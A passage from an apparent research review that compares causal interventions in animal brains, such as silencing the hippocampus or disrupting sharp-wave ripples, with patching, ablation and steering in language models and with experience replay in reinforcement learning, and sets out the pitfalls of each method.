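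den Bakker, Van Dijck and colleagues (2023), in *Sharp-wave-ripple-associated activity in the medial prefrontal cortex supports spatial rule switching*, silenced the supposed reader instead of the ripple. Their rats had to learn three sequences of alternating visits on a three-armed maze. During learning, the experimenters inhibited the prefrontal cortex either directly after ripples or after a random delay. The rats made fewer correct alternations when the inhibition came directly after ripples, and they persisted more with incorrect choices.

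This is good evidence that the timing of prefrontal activity relative to ripples matters for learning. It is the closest these experiments come to isolating a response to replay, but the inhibition followed ripples regardless of which path they contained. It also suppressed any prefrontal activity in that period, including activity that did not come from the hippocampus. The results would be the same if ripples only determined when the prefrontal cortex updated its own memory and gave it no information about where to go.

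### Cutting the connection

Another approach leaves the receiving area working but blocks its input from the hippocampus. Pinto-Correia, Caldeira-Bernardo and Remondes (2025), in *Optogenetic silencing of hippocampal inputs to the retrosplenial cortex*, did this for the retrosplenial cortex, an area that helps relate a map of the surroundings to the animal's own viewpoint. They gave hippocampal neurons a light-sensitive protein that suppresses activity, then shone light only on the ends of those neurons' fibres in the retrosplenial cortex.

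Eight rats with the protein and eight controls performed a memory task on a T-shaped maze. On each trial, a rat first ran to the only open arm. After 15 seconds in a box, it could enter either arm and had to choose the one it had not just visited. On half the trials, the light came on for about 1.4 seconds as the rat approached the junction to make its choice. Rats with the protein chose correctly on 73% of trials, compared with 81% for controls that received the same light. The rats with the protein also spent less time at the junction.

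The light was precisely targeted, but its effect outlasted it. The rats did just as badly on trials without light, and the impairment was still detectable on the third trial after the light had been on, about three minutes later. Other experiments have shown that this protein can make the ends of fibres more alkaline, which reduces transmission there for minutes. The silencing could therefore have interfered with learning which arm was open as well as with the later choice.

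The experiment shows that signals from the hippocampus to the retrosplenial cortex help with this task, but it does not show that those signals are replay. Pinto-Correia and colleagues did not detect ripples, and the light came on while the rats were running, when ripples are rare. Because the light's effect lasted for minutes, it probably also affected replay during pauses, along with all other hippocampal signals to that area. They also did not record how retrosplenial neurons responded.

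Babl and Sigurdsson (2025), in *The dorsal and ventral hippocampus contribute differentially to spatial working memory*, did record from a receiving area, the prefrontal cortex, while silencing part of the hippocampus. They trained mice on a similar task and silenced either the dorsal or the ventral end of the hippocampus during the first run, the 15-second delay or the choice.

Silencing the dorsal hippocampus during either run led to more errors. Silencing the ventral hippocampus did so only during the first run. Silencing either part during the delay, when the mouse was confined to the start box, had no effect. This counts against the idea that the mice needed to replay a path while waiting, especially since they did need the dorsal hippocampus a moment later. The evidence is limited because Babl and Sigurdsson silenced only one part at a time, and the other part may have been enough.

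With the hippocampus silenced, prefrontal neurons still represented the mouse's position, but with a different pattern of firing. When the dorsal part was silenced during the first run, 46% of prefrontal neurons varied their firing with position along the maze, compared with 44% normally. A decoder trained and tested on trials with silencing worked as well as one trained and tested on normal trials. But a decoder trained on normal trials worked less well on trials in which either part had been silenced during the first run.

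Babl and Sigurdsson used both the decoder trained on normal trials and a retrained one. If they had used only the first, they might have wrongly concluded that the prefrontal cortex had lost track of the mouse's position, and if they had used only the second, that the hippocampus had no influence.

Prefrontal information about which arm the mouse was visiting, however, declined only when Babl and Sigurdsson silenced the ventral hippocampus during the first run. Silencing the dorsal hippocampus during that run also caused errors later, yet the prefrontal neurons distinguished the two arms as well as before. The dorsal hippocampus must therefore have contributed in another way, perhaps through a different brain area or through a feature of prefrontal activity that this analysis did not measure. Babl and Sigurdsson found one such feature. When they silenced the dorsal hippocampus during the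 first run, prefrontal spikes were less closely timed to the local theta rhythm.

These results show that the prefrontal cortex responds to the hippocampus, but silencing a whole region removes its information about the current location, memories and replay together. A more specific test would silence hippocampal fibres in one receiving area only during replays of a particular path, while recording from that area. This would need a method that acts and wears off within a fraction of a second, unlike the protein that Pinto-Correia and colleagues used.

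### Replay without a hippocampus

Two brain areas can replay the same experience at the same time without one using the other's activity. Thompson, Rollik and colleagues (2026) showed this for a motor skill in *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus*. They trained mice to poke their noses into five ports in a fixed order and recorded from the dorsolateral striatum, a deep brain area that the mice needed to perform the sequence from memory.

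During sleep after training, striatal neurons replayed the firing patterns that had accompanied parts of the sequence. The replay was often faster than the original, could run forwards or backwards, and became more frequent during hippocampal ripples. Many neuroscientists have thought that the hippocampus coordinates such replay across the brain, and the link with ripples seems to support that view.

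Thompson and colleagues then destroyed most of the hippocampus on both sides in another group of mice. These mice learned the sequence as quickly as controls, and the three that the researchers recorded from still had striatal replay. Its structure was much the same as in intact mice, including a tendency to follow the order of the movements. In intact mice, only a small percentage of striatal replays coincided with ripples.

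Three animals are too few to rule out small changes, but they are enough to show that this replay can occur without the hippocampus. The result does not transfer directly to the W-track, because disrupting hippocampal ripples impairs learning there, whereas the mice could learn the motor skill without a hippocampus. Still, it shows that the kind of coordination Shin and colleagues found is weak evidence that the prefrontal cortex reads hippocampal replay. They would need to show that prefrontal replay changes or disappears when hippocampal replay is disrupted.

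### From the last word to the line break

Researchers can trace information along a chosen path in a language model by replacing only what passes through that path. Ma and Rui used two-stage path patching to find out how the rhyme reaches the line break in Gemma-3-27B, the only model in their study where replacing the activity at the line break changed the ending of the next line.

The researchers first looked for attention heads that attend strongly to the last word of the first line. At the line break, three heads in layers 28 and 30 gave that word an attention weight of at least 0.95 out of 1. Replacing the output of any one head had no measurable effect on the rhyme, and replacing the outputs of the top three together had almost none. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the top five, 46% of lines took the new rhyme.

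The two-stage version checks that the last word of the first line causes the effect through those heads. For example, the original line might end in "fright" and the alternative in "fear".

1. Run the model on the "fright" prompt, but replace the activity at "fright" with activity from "fear". Record what the five heads then output at the line break.
2. Run the model on the unaltered "fright" prompt. At the line break, replace the outputs of the five heads with the recorded ones, and let the model write the second line.

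In the second run, the word "fright" and its activity were intact, and information about "fear" could enter only through the five heads at the line break. 57% of the lines switched to the new rhyme. Replacing all the activity at the line break, in the single layer where this worked best, had redirected 63%, so the five heads recovered about 90% of the full effect (57/63).

Replacing the outputs of the feed-forward components, which process each token separately, never produced the new rhyme. Adding more heads lowered the rate to 47% with ten heads and 32% with fifteen, perhaps because the extra heads brought in conflicting information.

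These percentages are also uncertain because they come from only five pairs of prompts. Only the last word differs within a pair, so the simple and two-stage versions should give similar results, and the gap between 46% and 57% may be noise. The 90% figure is uncertain enough that the true recovery could be complete.

The experiment also tests only whether the five heads are sufficient. To find out whether the model needs them, a researcher could replace the activity at "fright" with activity from "fear" while holding the five heads at their original outputs. If the heads are the only important route, the model should keep the original rhyme. The rhyme might still change, because Maar and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B can also draw directly on the first line's last word when writing the second line.

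### What reads the line break?

Path patching shows how information about the rhyme gets to the line break. If the model uses that information as a plan, the computation at later tokens must also read it from the line break and use it to choose words. Ma and Rui did not identify the components that do this.

Maar and colleagues' blocking experiment suggests that later tokens read the line break, because when the last word was blocked, the model could rhyme only if the line break was still available. But blocking all access to a token does not show which attention heads normally read it.

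The route is better identified in the chess network Leela, where a single attention connection carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Jenner and colleagues blocked this connection but did not send different information through it. One could test whether the plan's content affects the receiving square by sending information about another future move and checking whether Leela's output shifts toward the corresponding first move.

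A researcher could run a similar test on rhymes by replacing the activity at the line break, recording how the outputs of the attention heads that draw on it change while the model writes the second line, and inserting only those changes into an unaltered run. If the new rhyme appeared, those heads would be sufficient to carry the plan. The researcher could then keep the line break altered but restore the heads' original outputs. If the original rhyme returned, the altered plan must have been acting through those heads.

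Causal abstraction is a stricter test because it checks a complete account of the computation across many inputs. The researcher first writes a simple causal model. In a model of writing a couplet, the last word of the first line might determine a rhyme sound, the sound determine the next line's ending, and the ending affect the words before it. The researcher then matches each variable in the model to some of the network's activity. For example, the rhyme sound might correspond to activity at the line break.

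Next, the researcher runs the simple model on one prompt, but sets one variable to the value it would have for another prompt. The researcher then swaps the corresponding activity in the network and checks whether the output changes as the simple model predicts. Some swaps should change the rhyme, but swapping the rhyme sounds of "fright" and "light" should not, because they are the same. If that swap changes the rhyme or the topic of the line, the activity contains something that the simple model left out.

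The simple model can also include the reader as a separate variable. It then has to predict how the reader responds to each change in the plan, and what happens when the researcher alters the plan and the reader independently. If the network behaved as predicted, that would be much stronger evidence of readout than a successful change of rhyme. The result would still depend on how the researcher mapped the model's variables to the network's activity, because with a sufficiently complicated mapping, a network can appear to fit almost any model.

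Ma and Rui suggest a related method, causal scrubbing, as a next step. It takes activity that should be irrelevant under the proposed account and replaces it with activity from other inputs. If the account is right, the model should still rhyme.

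## When does an intervention give the wrong answer?

An experimenter can silence the right cells or patch the right layer and still reach the wrong conclusion. Behaviour may stay the same even though the brain or network was using the plan, because it had another way to produce the same action (a false negative). Behaviour may also change because the intervention damaged something other than the plan (a false positive).

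### A plan with a backup copy

Suppose a rat's brain holds two copies of its plan for a maze with two arms, and the copies always agree. The area that controls the turn uses copy A, and uses copy B only if copy A is missing. If both are missing, the rat guesses.

| Intervention | Turns that match the original plan |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Remove copy A | 100% |
| Remove copy B | 100% |
| Remove both | 50% |
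| Switch copy A to the other arm | 0% |
| Switch copy B to the other arm | 100% |
| Remove copy A and switch copy B to the other arm | 0% |

Removing one copy of a plan can wrongly suggest that the copy was unused if another copy can replace it. Suppose a rat has two copies of its plan, A and B, and follows B only when A is missing. Removing A changes nothing, because the rat then follows B, even though A determined every turn until then. Removing only B also changes nothing, so an experimenter who removed one copy at a time would conclude that the rat uses neither. Removing both shows that at least one matters, and changing the turn specified by each copy separately shows which one the rat normally follows.

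Copy B is harder to classify because, as long as copy A is intact, it looks exactly like a representation that nothing ever reads. Switching copy B sends the rat the other way only when copy A is gone.

A less accurate backup makes the main copy of a plan look less important than it is. Suppose copy A controls every turn a rat makes, and copy B, which takes over when A is removed, matches the plan on only 80% of trials. Removing copy A would lower the rat's performance from 100% to 80%. Since chance is 50%, copy A would seem to account for only two fifths of the rat's above-chance performance, rather than all of it.

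Gemma-3-27B seems to have a backup of this kind, since Maar and colleagues had to block both the last word of the first line and the line break to stop the model from rhyming.

### Compensation after damage

Eye movements provide a real example in animals. According to the review *Methods matter*, the frontal eye field and the midbrain's superior colliculus each connect directly to the brainstem circuit that moves the eyes. Stimulating either one makes the eyes jump. Permanently losing one causes animals only temporary difficulty, but losing both causes lasting deficits.

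Animals can recover from an intervention, so the result can depend on when the experimenter tests them. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes an extreme example in adult songbirds. The researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC, an area that helps to control song. The birds' songs were severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days, then became very similar to the originals again. If the researchers had tested the birds only after this recovery, they would have found almost no effect on song.

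Even after the songs had recovered, recordings showed that neurons fired less than normal while the lights were off and that one slow rhythm remained unusually strong. Normal behaviour therefore did not mean that the circuit was working as before.

Closed-loop disruption gives the brain much less time to reorganise than a lesion does, but the brain can still switch immediately to an existing backup.

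### Self-repair in language models

Language models can compensate for an ablation within a single run. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer and found that another layer made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so teaches it to cope without them. Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied the same phenomenon in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*.

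McGrath and colleagues also found that late feed-forward layers lower the score of the most likely next word. If an ablation has already weakened that word, these layers may lower it less, which would hide part of the damage.

A researcher can check for self-repair by holding the later layers at their original outputs. Suppose a component adds 3 to the score of "night", and later layers add an extra 2 when it is missing. Ablating the component lowers the final score by only 1, but by the full 3 if the later layers are held fixed.

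Later layers can counteract steering as well. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, layers partly cancel what the previous layer added, even without an intervention. Doubling one layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the contribution sometimes made the next layer add some of it back, mostly early in the network.

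The size of the correction depends on the direction of the added activity. If an experimenter adds a vector Δ and the next layer responds with λΔ, then (1 + λ)Δ remains. Patrawala and colleagues found that λ clustered around −1 and 0.5 for the strongest parts of a layer's output. A steering vector of a given length could therefore disappear or grow by half, depending on its direction.

This may explain why researchers have sometimes had to amplify a feature to ten times its natural maximum before it affected the output. Patrawala and colleagues suggest steering along directions that the next layer does not correct, which would allow smaller interventions.

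In Llama 3.1 8B, line breaks were among the tokens with the most corrections, averaging 12.4 across the layers, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". This is a reason for caution when steering at a line break fails to change a rhyme. But these corrections cannot explain Ma and Rui's null results in Llama models, because they replaced the line break's activity in every layer at once, overwriting any correction there. Later tokens could still have compensated by drawing on the last word of the first line.

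### Disuse or backup in the mouse prefrontal cortex

Sajid, Zhou and Castro-Alamancos (2026), in *Medial prefrontal cortex encodes but is not required to generate goal-directed actions*, put mice in a box with two compartments. After one tone, a mouse got a mild foot shock unless it crossed to the other compartment within seven seconds. In the hardest version of the task, there was also a different tone, after which the mouse got a shock if it crossed.

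Much of the activity the researchers recorded from inhibitory neurons in the prefrontal cortex followed the mouse's movements, as did much of the activity of neurons in the visual cortex. But even after the researchers accounted for movement, some prefrontal neurons responded more when a mouse crossed to avoid a shock than when it crossed for no reason. In the hardest task, the group that showed this difference most consistently made up about a tenth of the neurons.

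The researchers then silenced the prefrontal cortex in two ways. In six mice, light activated a protein that inhibits neurons directly. In another 13, light excited inhibitory neurons, which shut down the cells around them. Recordings from three mice confirmed that the second method stopped almost all activity.

The mice learned to avoid the shock as quickly as controls did, even with the area silenced on every trial. In the hardest task, silencing made them slightly worse at staying put, by less than 15%. Silencing the visual cortex had a similar effect, so the deficit was not specific to the prefrontal cortex. Ten mice that received light but had no light-sensitive protein showed no deficit, which rules out the light itself as the cause.

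An earlier experiment from the same laboratory provides a positive control. In *A forebrain hub for cautious actions via the midbrain*, Zhou, Sajid and colleagues (2026) used the same inhibitory protein to silence the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. This made six mice much worse at crossing in time, and brighter light had a stronger effect. The mice still fled as soon as the shock began, so they could move and feel pain. Silencing with this protein can therefore cause a deficit that the task detects, although the protein may not have worked equally well in the prefrontal cortex.

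A reviewer of the prefrontal study objected that deeper brain areas might have compensated. Sajid and colleagues replied that compensation usually causes some impairment while it develops, and they had seen none. This is a good answer if compensation is slow, as it was in the songbirds, but it doesn't rule out an immediate switch to those areas, which would cause no impairment. Mice that learned the task with their prefrontal cortex silenced could also have relied on other areas from the start.

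Three further experiments could help to separate disuse from backup.

- Silence the prefrontal cortex together with another area that might replace it. If the prefrontal cortex is a backup, losing both should do more harm than losing the other area alone.
- Impose the prefrontal activity for crossing when the mouse should stay put. If the mouse crosses, it can use that activity. If it doesn't, the experimenter has to try again with the likely main route silenced.
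- Record from the area that controls the action. If it takes over a backup signal when the prefrontal cortex goes silent, the source of its input should change even though the mouse behaves normally.

The subthalamic nucleus would be a poor choice of second area at full light power, because silencing it alone prevents most crossings and leaves little performance to lose.

Other experiments have found that the prefrontal cortex does matter under threat. *Dynamical prefrontal population coding during defensive behaviours* (Jercog, Winke and colleagues, 2021) reported that silencing it affected which defensive action mice chose, depending on when it was silenced. *Prefrontal circuits encode both general danger and specific threat representations* (Martin-Fernandez, Menegolla and colleagues, 2023) found that silencing it impaired both performance and the ability to tell threats apart. The tasks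 differed, so mice may need the area for some decisions but not others, and a null result in one task is weak evidence about other tasks.

### How small an effect could the experiment detect?

An experiment can also miss a real effect because it has too few trials. Its statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size. To have 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference between two conditions must be about 2.8 times its standard error. If the success rates are p₁ and p₂, with n independent trials in each condition, the standard error is

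√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n].

Suppose a rat normally chooses correctly 80% of the time. With 100 trials per condition, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting the intervention's effect only if the intervention lowers accuracy by at least about 18 percentage points. With 400 trials per condition, a drop of a little over 8 points is enough.

Trials from the same animal are usually not independent. If different animals receive the two treatments and each completes m trials, the effective number of trials is the total divided by

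1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between trials from the same animal. With five animals per group, 80 trials each and a ρ of only 0.05, 400 trials carry as much information as about 81 independent ones. The experiment could then reliably detect only a drop of about 20 points.

"No significant difference" is hard to interpret without a confidence interval. Researchers can decide before the experiment how large a drop the planning hypothesis predicts, then check whether the interval excludes it. For example, the interval from Deceuninck and Kloosterman's first task included both no effect and the eight-point drop that Jadhav and colleagues had found. Sajid and colleagues detected a deficit of less than 15% in staying put, which suggests that they would have noticed a large deficit in crossing.

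### Disturbing a connected area

Brain areas rely on regular input from one another, so suddenly silencing one can disrupt another that actually produces the behavior. Otchy and colleagues showed this in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015). Briefly inactivating the motor cortex in rats, or an area called Nif in songbirds, severely impaired the animals' learned movements and songs. Yet both skills recovered without further intervention after permanent damage to the same areas.

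In the birds, silencing Nif disturbed HVC, which receives signals from it. After a permanent lesion of Nif, HVC's activity and the song both recovered within days. This parallel recovery is good evidence that much of the initial harm came from the disturbance in HVC, although HVC may also have taken over a job that Nif normally does. An experimenter who had only silenced Nif briefly might have concluded that it contained instructions the bird needed.

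Silencing one brain area can disrupt others that rely on its input, which could confound experiments on decoded plans. If a rat turns the wrong way while its hippocampus is silenced, it may have lost its plan, or its prefrontal cortex may be working badly without its usual input. Recording from connected areas during the silencing would help distinguish these explanations, as would testing whether the rat recovers when the silencing continues for days.

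Stimulation can also do harm without removing the event that triggers it. Nokia and colleagues used light flashes that left the ripples intact, and they trained their rabbits in pairs. Whenever their equipment detected a ripple in one rabbit, a light flashed for both, so the second rabbit saw the same number of flashes but at times unrelated to its own ripples.

Rabbits whose own ripples triggered the light learned more slowly than their partners (p = 0.043), although both groups had similar numbers of ripples. The light changed the activity after each ripple by evoking a theta-like rhythm that does not normally accompany ripples. When the flashes stopped, the two groups learned equally well.

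If the light had also shortened the ripples, the experimenters might have attributed all of the learning impairment to that. The paired rabbits, which saw flashes at times unrelated to their ripples, were an essential control because they also seemed to learn more slowly than rabbits that saw no light. The comparison with the no-light group is less secure, since that group consisted of rabbits whose electrodes had missed the target rather than rabbits chosen at random.

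### States that never arise naturally

An intervention can put a network in a state that no ordinary input would produce. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common methods can do this, including adding a vector equal to the average difference between two groups of activations. Ma and Rui used this kind of vector to steer rhymes, as did Maar and colleagues.

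Patching can put a network in an unnatural state even when every number comes from a natural one. Suppose a network's natural states fill a circle of radius 1 centered at (0, 0). Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

A small network designed by Grant and colleagues shows how this can mislead. It answers "yes" if any of its three hidden units is active. One of those units computes

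max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄).

Two natural inputs to this layer, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), lead to "yes", and two others, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), lead to "no". The unit is silent for all four, so it does not contribute to the network's normal answers.

The average difference between the "yes" and "no" states is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit's output rises to 0.5. The network now answers "yes", as the experimenter predicted, but only because the intervention activated a normally silent unit.

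An unnatural state may also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same unit makes a third answer more likely, so after the intervention some values of an additional input produce that answer when they naturally would not. An experimenter who tested only one context could miss this change.

Unnatural states can be harmless. If the next layer's weights W map an added vector v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v to the activity h doesn't change that layer's output. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure from natural activity matters depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

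Researchers can measure how far a steered state lies from natural ones and check which normally silent units it activates. They can also confirm the result with a different method. In Gemma-3-27B, steering and whole-activity patching at the line break both changed the rhyme. Because the patched activity came from a real prompt, this agreement makes it less likely that steering worked only by creating an unnatural state.

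### Patching through a dormant pathway

Patching along a single direction can succeed even when the network does not normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a network that simply copies its input x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃.

The first unit contains the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected to the output but is always zero, so only the third carries the signal.

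Suppose the input is 1, and the experimenter patches in activity from a run with input 5, but only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output that input 5 produces, but h₃ hasn't changed. The patch produced it by using the difference in h₁, the disconnected unit, to activate h₂, the dormant one.

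Erasing the direction would be just as misleading, because the output would fall to 0. If we hold h₂ at its natural value of zero, the same patch gives (3, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1, which exposes the problem.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model completed sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The researchers searched one feed-forward layer for a direction that would shift the model's output toward the wrong name. Patching along that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, although patching the whole layer slightly increased that preference.

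Patching along only the part of the direction that can affect the layer's output reduced the effect to 13.5%. For a direction in the model's main stream of activity, which carries information between layers, the same test reduced the effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Values above 100% mean that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, disagreed that such effects are illusions. They applied the test to h₃, the unit that actually carries the signal in the copying network. Patching the readable part of that direction gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a genuine route.

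That figure depends on leaving the readable part at its reduced length. If the experimenter rescales it to length 1, the output is 5 for both the genuine and misleading directions. With or without rescaling, the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, because the output layer uses only one combination of the hidden units.

Wu and colleagues also pointed out that patching the suspect direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time, which they regarded as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues argued that a partial shift still matters because several components may contribute to one answer. Their dispute is a good reason to report both how far the probabilities moved and how often the answer changed, and to compare patching the direction with patching the whole component.

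### Zero, average or borrowed activity

Ablation requires a replacement value, and the choice of value can determine the result. Suppose a component always has the value 6, whatever the network plans, and later layers work only when they receive that 6. Setting it to zero would ruin the network's performance, even though the component carries no information about the plan. Replacing it with its average, or with its value on another input, would change nothing.

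Averaging states can also produce an unnatural state. In Grant and colleagues' small network, the two "yes" states average to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). None of the three hidden units responds to this state, so the network outputs "no". An experimenter who replaced each "yes" state with the average would wrongly conclude that the answer depended on the difference between them.

Resampled ablation replaces a component's value with its value on another input, so the replacement is one that occurs naturally. But the new value may conflict with the rest of the network's activity, and it can install another plan rather than remove the original. If two plans are equally common, a random replacement will contain the original plan half the time.

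Experimenters can use this by grouping replacements by plan, as in the earlier example of swapping the rhyme sounds of "fright" and "light". If a replacement with the same plan does as much harm as one with a different plan, the plan's content probably doesn't explain the harm.

### Choosing controls

Each control has its own blind spot, so a convincing experiment usually needs several.

| Control | Error it can detect | What it can miss |
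|---|---|---|
| Give the same stimulation after a delay or at random times | General effects of the stimulation | Harm from disturbing activity that normally follows the event |
| Add a random vector of the same size | Effects of any large disturbance | A dormant pathway that only the chosen vector activates |
| Use the method where it should cause a deficit | A weak method or an insensitive task | Poor silencing in the area of interest |
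| Vary the strength | Effects that appear only at extreme settings | A backup that hides the effect at every strength |
| Remove several candidates together | Redundant copies | A further copy that nobody has identified |
| Test other abilities | General impairment | A mild impairment that shows up only in the hardest task |

Random vectors were especially informative in the rhyme studies, where they showed that almost anything has more influence just before the rhyme.

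Varying the strength of silencing can help distinguish a specific effect from a general one. In the subthalamic nucleus, brighter light prevented more crossings. In the prefrontal cortex, the small deficit in staying put was significant at 10 and 20 milliwatts but fell just short of significance at 30. An effect that does not grow with the strength of silencing is less likely to come from the loss of activity, though the small number of mice makes this comparison uncertain.

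An experimenter who removes two brain areas together also needs to test the effect of removing each one alone. If removing either area lowers a rat's score by 10 percentage points and removing both lowers it by 20, the areas may contribute separately. A much larger drop after removing both suggests that each area can partly replace the other. It could also mean that the rat tolerates one injury but not two, so the experimenter still has to check that the rat can run, see and find food in a task that does not require the plan.

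## Which network experiment corresponds to disrupting ripples?

Disrupting ripples and ablating or patching activity in a network both remove or change activity that may contain a plan, but they often test different things. Girardeau and colleagues cut ripples short after each day's training and measured how the loss affected the rats' learning. Ma and Rui patched activity in Gemma-3-27B after it had finished learning, so they could affect only the couplet the model was writing.

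A network's output is f(x, h; θ), where x is the input, h is the network's current activity and θ is its weights. Patching changes h but not θ, so if the experimenter clears the activity and gives the network a new input, it behaves as it did before patching. Changing how a network trains alters θ, and the effect remains after the experimenter stops intervening.

Researchers can't freeze the connections in a rat's brain as they can freeze a network's weights. Those connections can change while the rat is choosing, so a pulse just before a choice could affect both that choice and later ones. A crossover experiment could help separate these effects. Half the rats would learn a task with their ripples intact and half with them disrupted, and every rat would then do the task under both conditions.

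- If ripples matter only for learning, the rats that learned with disruption should still do badly when their ripples return, and disruption should not affect the others.
- If ripples matter only for the current choice, performance should depend on whether the ripples are intact during the test, not on how the rat was trained.

Jadhav and colleagues made one of these switches when they disrupted ripples in three trained rats. The opposite switch would be informative only for the first few trials, because the rats could start learning normally as soon as their ripples returned.

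### Learning or choice, event or content

Experiments also differ in whether they remove a whole event or change its content. Three network studies add to the comparison. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) trained game-playing programs with and without a store of past experience. *ExGRPO* (2025) varied which past attempts a language model reused for training. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) built a network that simulates routes before it moves, then interfered with the simulated routes.

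| | Whole event | Content |
|---|---|---|
| During learning | Animal: Girardeau and colleagues cut ripples short after training. Network: Mnih and colleagues trained programs without replay. | Animal: Gridchyn and colleagues disrupted replay of one board more than another. Network: *ExGRPO* changed which attempts the model replayed. |
| At decision time | Animal: Jadhav and colleagues disrupted ripples in three trained rats. Network: Jensen and colleagues stopped a trained network from imagining routes. | Animal: **empty**. Network: Bush and colleagues changed the planned route in a trained Sokoban network. |

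Most ripple experiments belong in the top left cell and most patching experiments in the bottom right, so they differ in both the timing and the target of the intervention. If the rats learn badly and the Sokoban network takes a detour, the two results don't support the same claim about plans.

### Training without experience replay

Removing experience replay while a network trains is the closest counterpart to disrupting ripples over many days. Mnih and colleagues used experience replay to train the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen image and the score. The network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after taking action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. Training repeats four steps.

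1. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to explore.
2. It stores the experience as (s, a, r, s′): the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation.
3. It draws 32 experiences at random from a store, or buffer, of the most recent million frames.
4. For each, it adjusts the weights to bring Q(s, a) closer to r + γ · max Q⁻(s′, a′). Here γ is 0.99, the maximum is over the possible next actions a′, and Q⁻ is an older copy of the network that the program updates only occasionally.

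Replay lets the program learn from each experience many times. Consecutive frames are very similar, so drawing experiences at random also gives the program more varied examples to learn from. Replay also prevents a feedback loop in which a program that currently prefers going left sees mostly the left side of the screen, learns mostly from that, and gets stuck.

Mnih and colleagues tested every combination of replay on or off, the older copy on or off, and three learning rates. They trained each program for 10 million frames, tested it at regular intervals, and recorded its highest average score. Turning replay off lowered the scores. Testing several learning rates mattered because a program without replay might have scored poorly only because its adjustments were too large.

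Newer work shows that this result depends on the rest of the learning algorithm. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) cut the buffer to a single experience, which the program used immediately and discarded. Standard algorithms, including DQN, failed to learn stably even after tuning. But the paper introduced algorithms that learn reliably this way, and *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on them.

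According to *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026), much of the improvement comes from keeping the network's inputs and activations on a consistent scale. Researchers have trained robots from scratch without replay to reach for things and navigate, although learning to walk on four legs or handle objects this way remains inefficient. So the older algorithms needed replay, but learning in general does not. Similarly, a deficit after ripple disruption shows that a particular brain needs ripples for a particular task, but another form of learning might still succeed.

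Replay also helps language models, though partly for a different reason. *ARPO* (2025) trained a model to operate a computer through its screen. The training method compares several attempts at the same task. In its simplest form, it gives each attempt a learning signal equal to its reward minus the group's average. If four attempts all fail, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If a stored success replaces one of them, the average reward is 0.25, so the success gets a signal of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. The model succeeded on 81.25% of tasks like those in its training with replay, compared with 68.8% without it.

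In *R^3* (2026), removing replay from a language model's training lowered its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 47.50 to 35.62. Its score on another mathematics test fell less, from 34.21 to 30.95.

Closed-loop equipment misses some ripples and interrupts others late, so animal experiments tend to reduce replay rather than eliminate it. *Hybrid Belief Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Coordinated Spatial Exploration* (2026) tested one form of reduction by randomly discarding up to 80% of experiences before they reached the buffer. Learning remained stable when 40% or less were discarded, and discarding more mainly slowed it down. However, this method reduces the variety of stored experiences without necessarily reducing how often the program replays them, whereas interrupting ripples reduces the amount of complete replay.

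### Where the comparison breaks down

Mnih and colleagues suggested that the hippocampus might do something like experience replay by reactivating recent paths during rest to update the brain's estimates of value. The comparison is useful, but a replay buffer differs from the hippocampus in several ways.

The buffer stores exact records, whereas hippocampal replay can trace shortcuts that the rat has never taken. A program that generates its own training examples may be a better comparison. Nalluru and colleagues describe an early design of this kind, the Helmholtz machine. It alternates between a wake phase, in which it infers the hidden causes of its sensory input, and a sleep phase, in which it generates examples from causes it has selected itself. Because the causes of these examples are known, the correct answers are available for improving its inferences. Removing the sleep phase would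 be closer to disrupting a rat's ripples during rest than deleting a buffer would.

DQN also deliberately shuffles its experiences, whereas hippocampal activity looks like a plan because it follows an ordered path. If a brain used replay only as DQN does, replaying the steps of a path out of order might do little harm, as long as each step still led to the right next place.

A buffer also has no separate reader. The training program takes out a record and uses it to calculate how to change the weights. We know this because programmers wrote the program to do so, whereas we have no guarantee that a rat's brain uses what it replays.

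Finally, deleting the replay buffer after training does not change how DQN plays, because it chooses actions from the current screen and its weights. Replay in DQN therefore matters for learning but not for the current choice. Researchers cannot separate these roles as cleanly in a rat, whose ripples may serve both.

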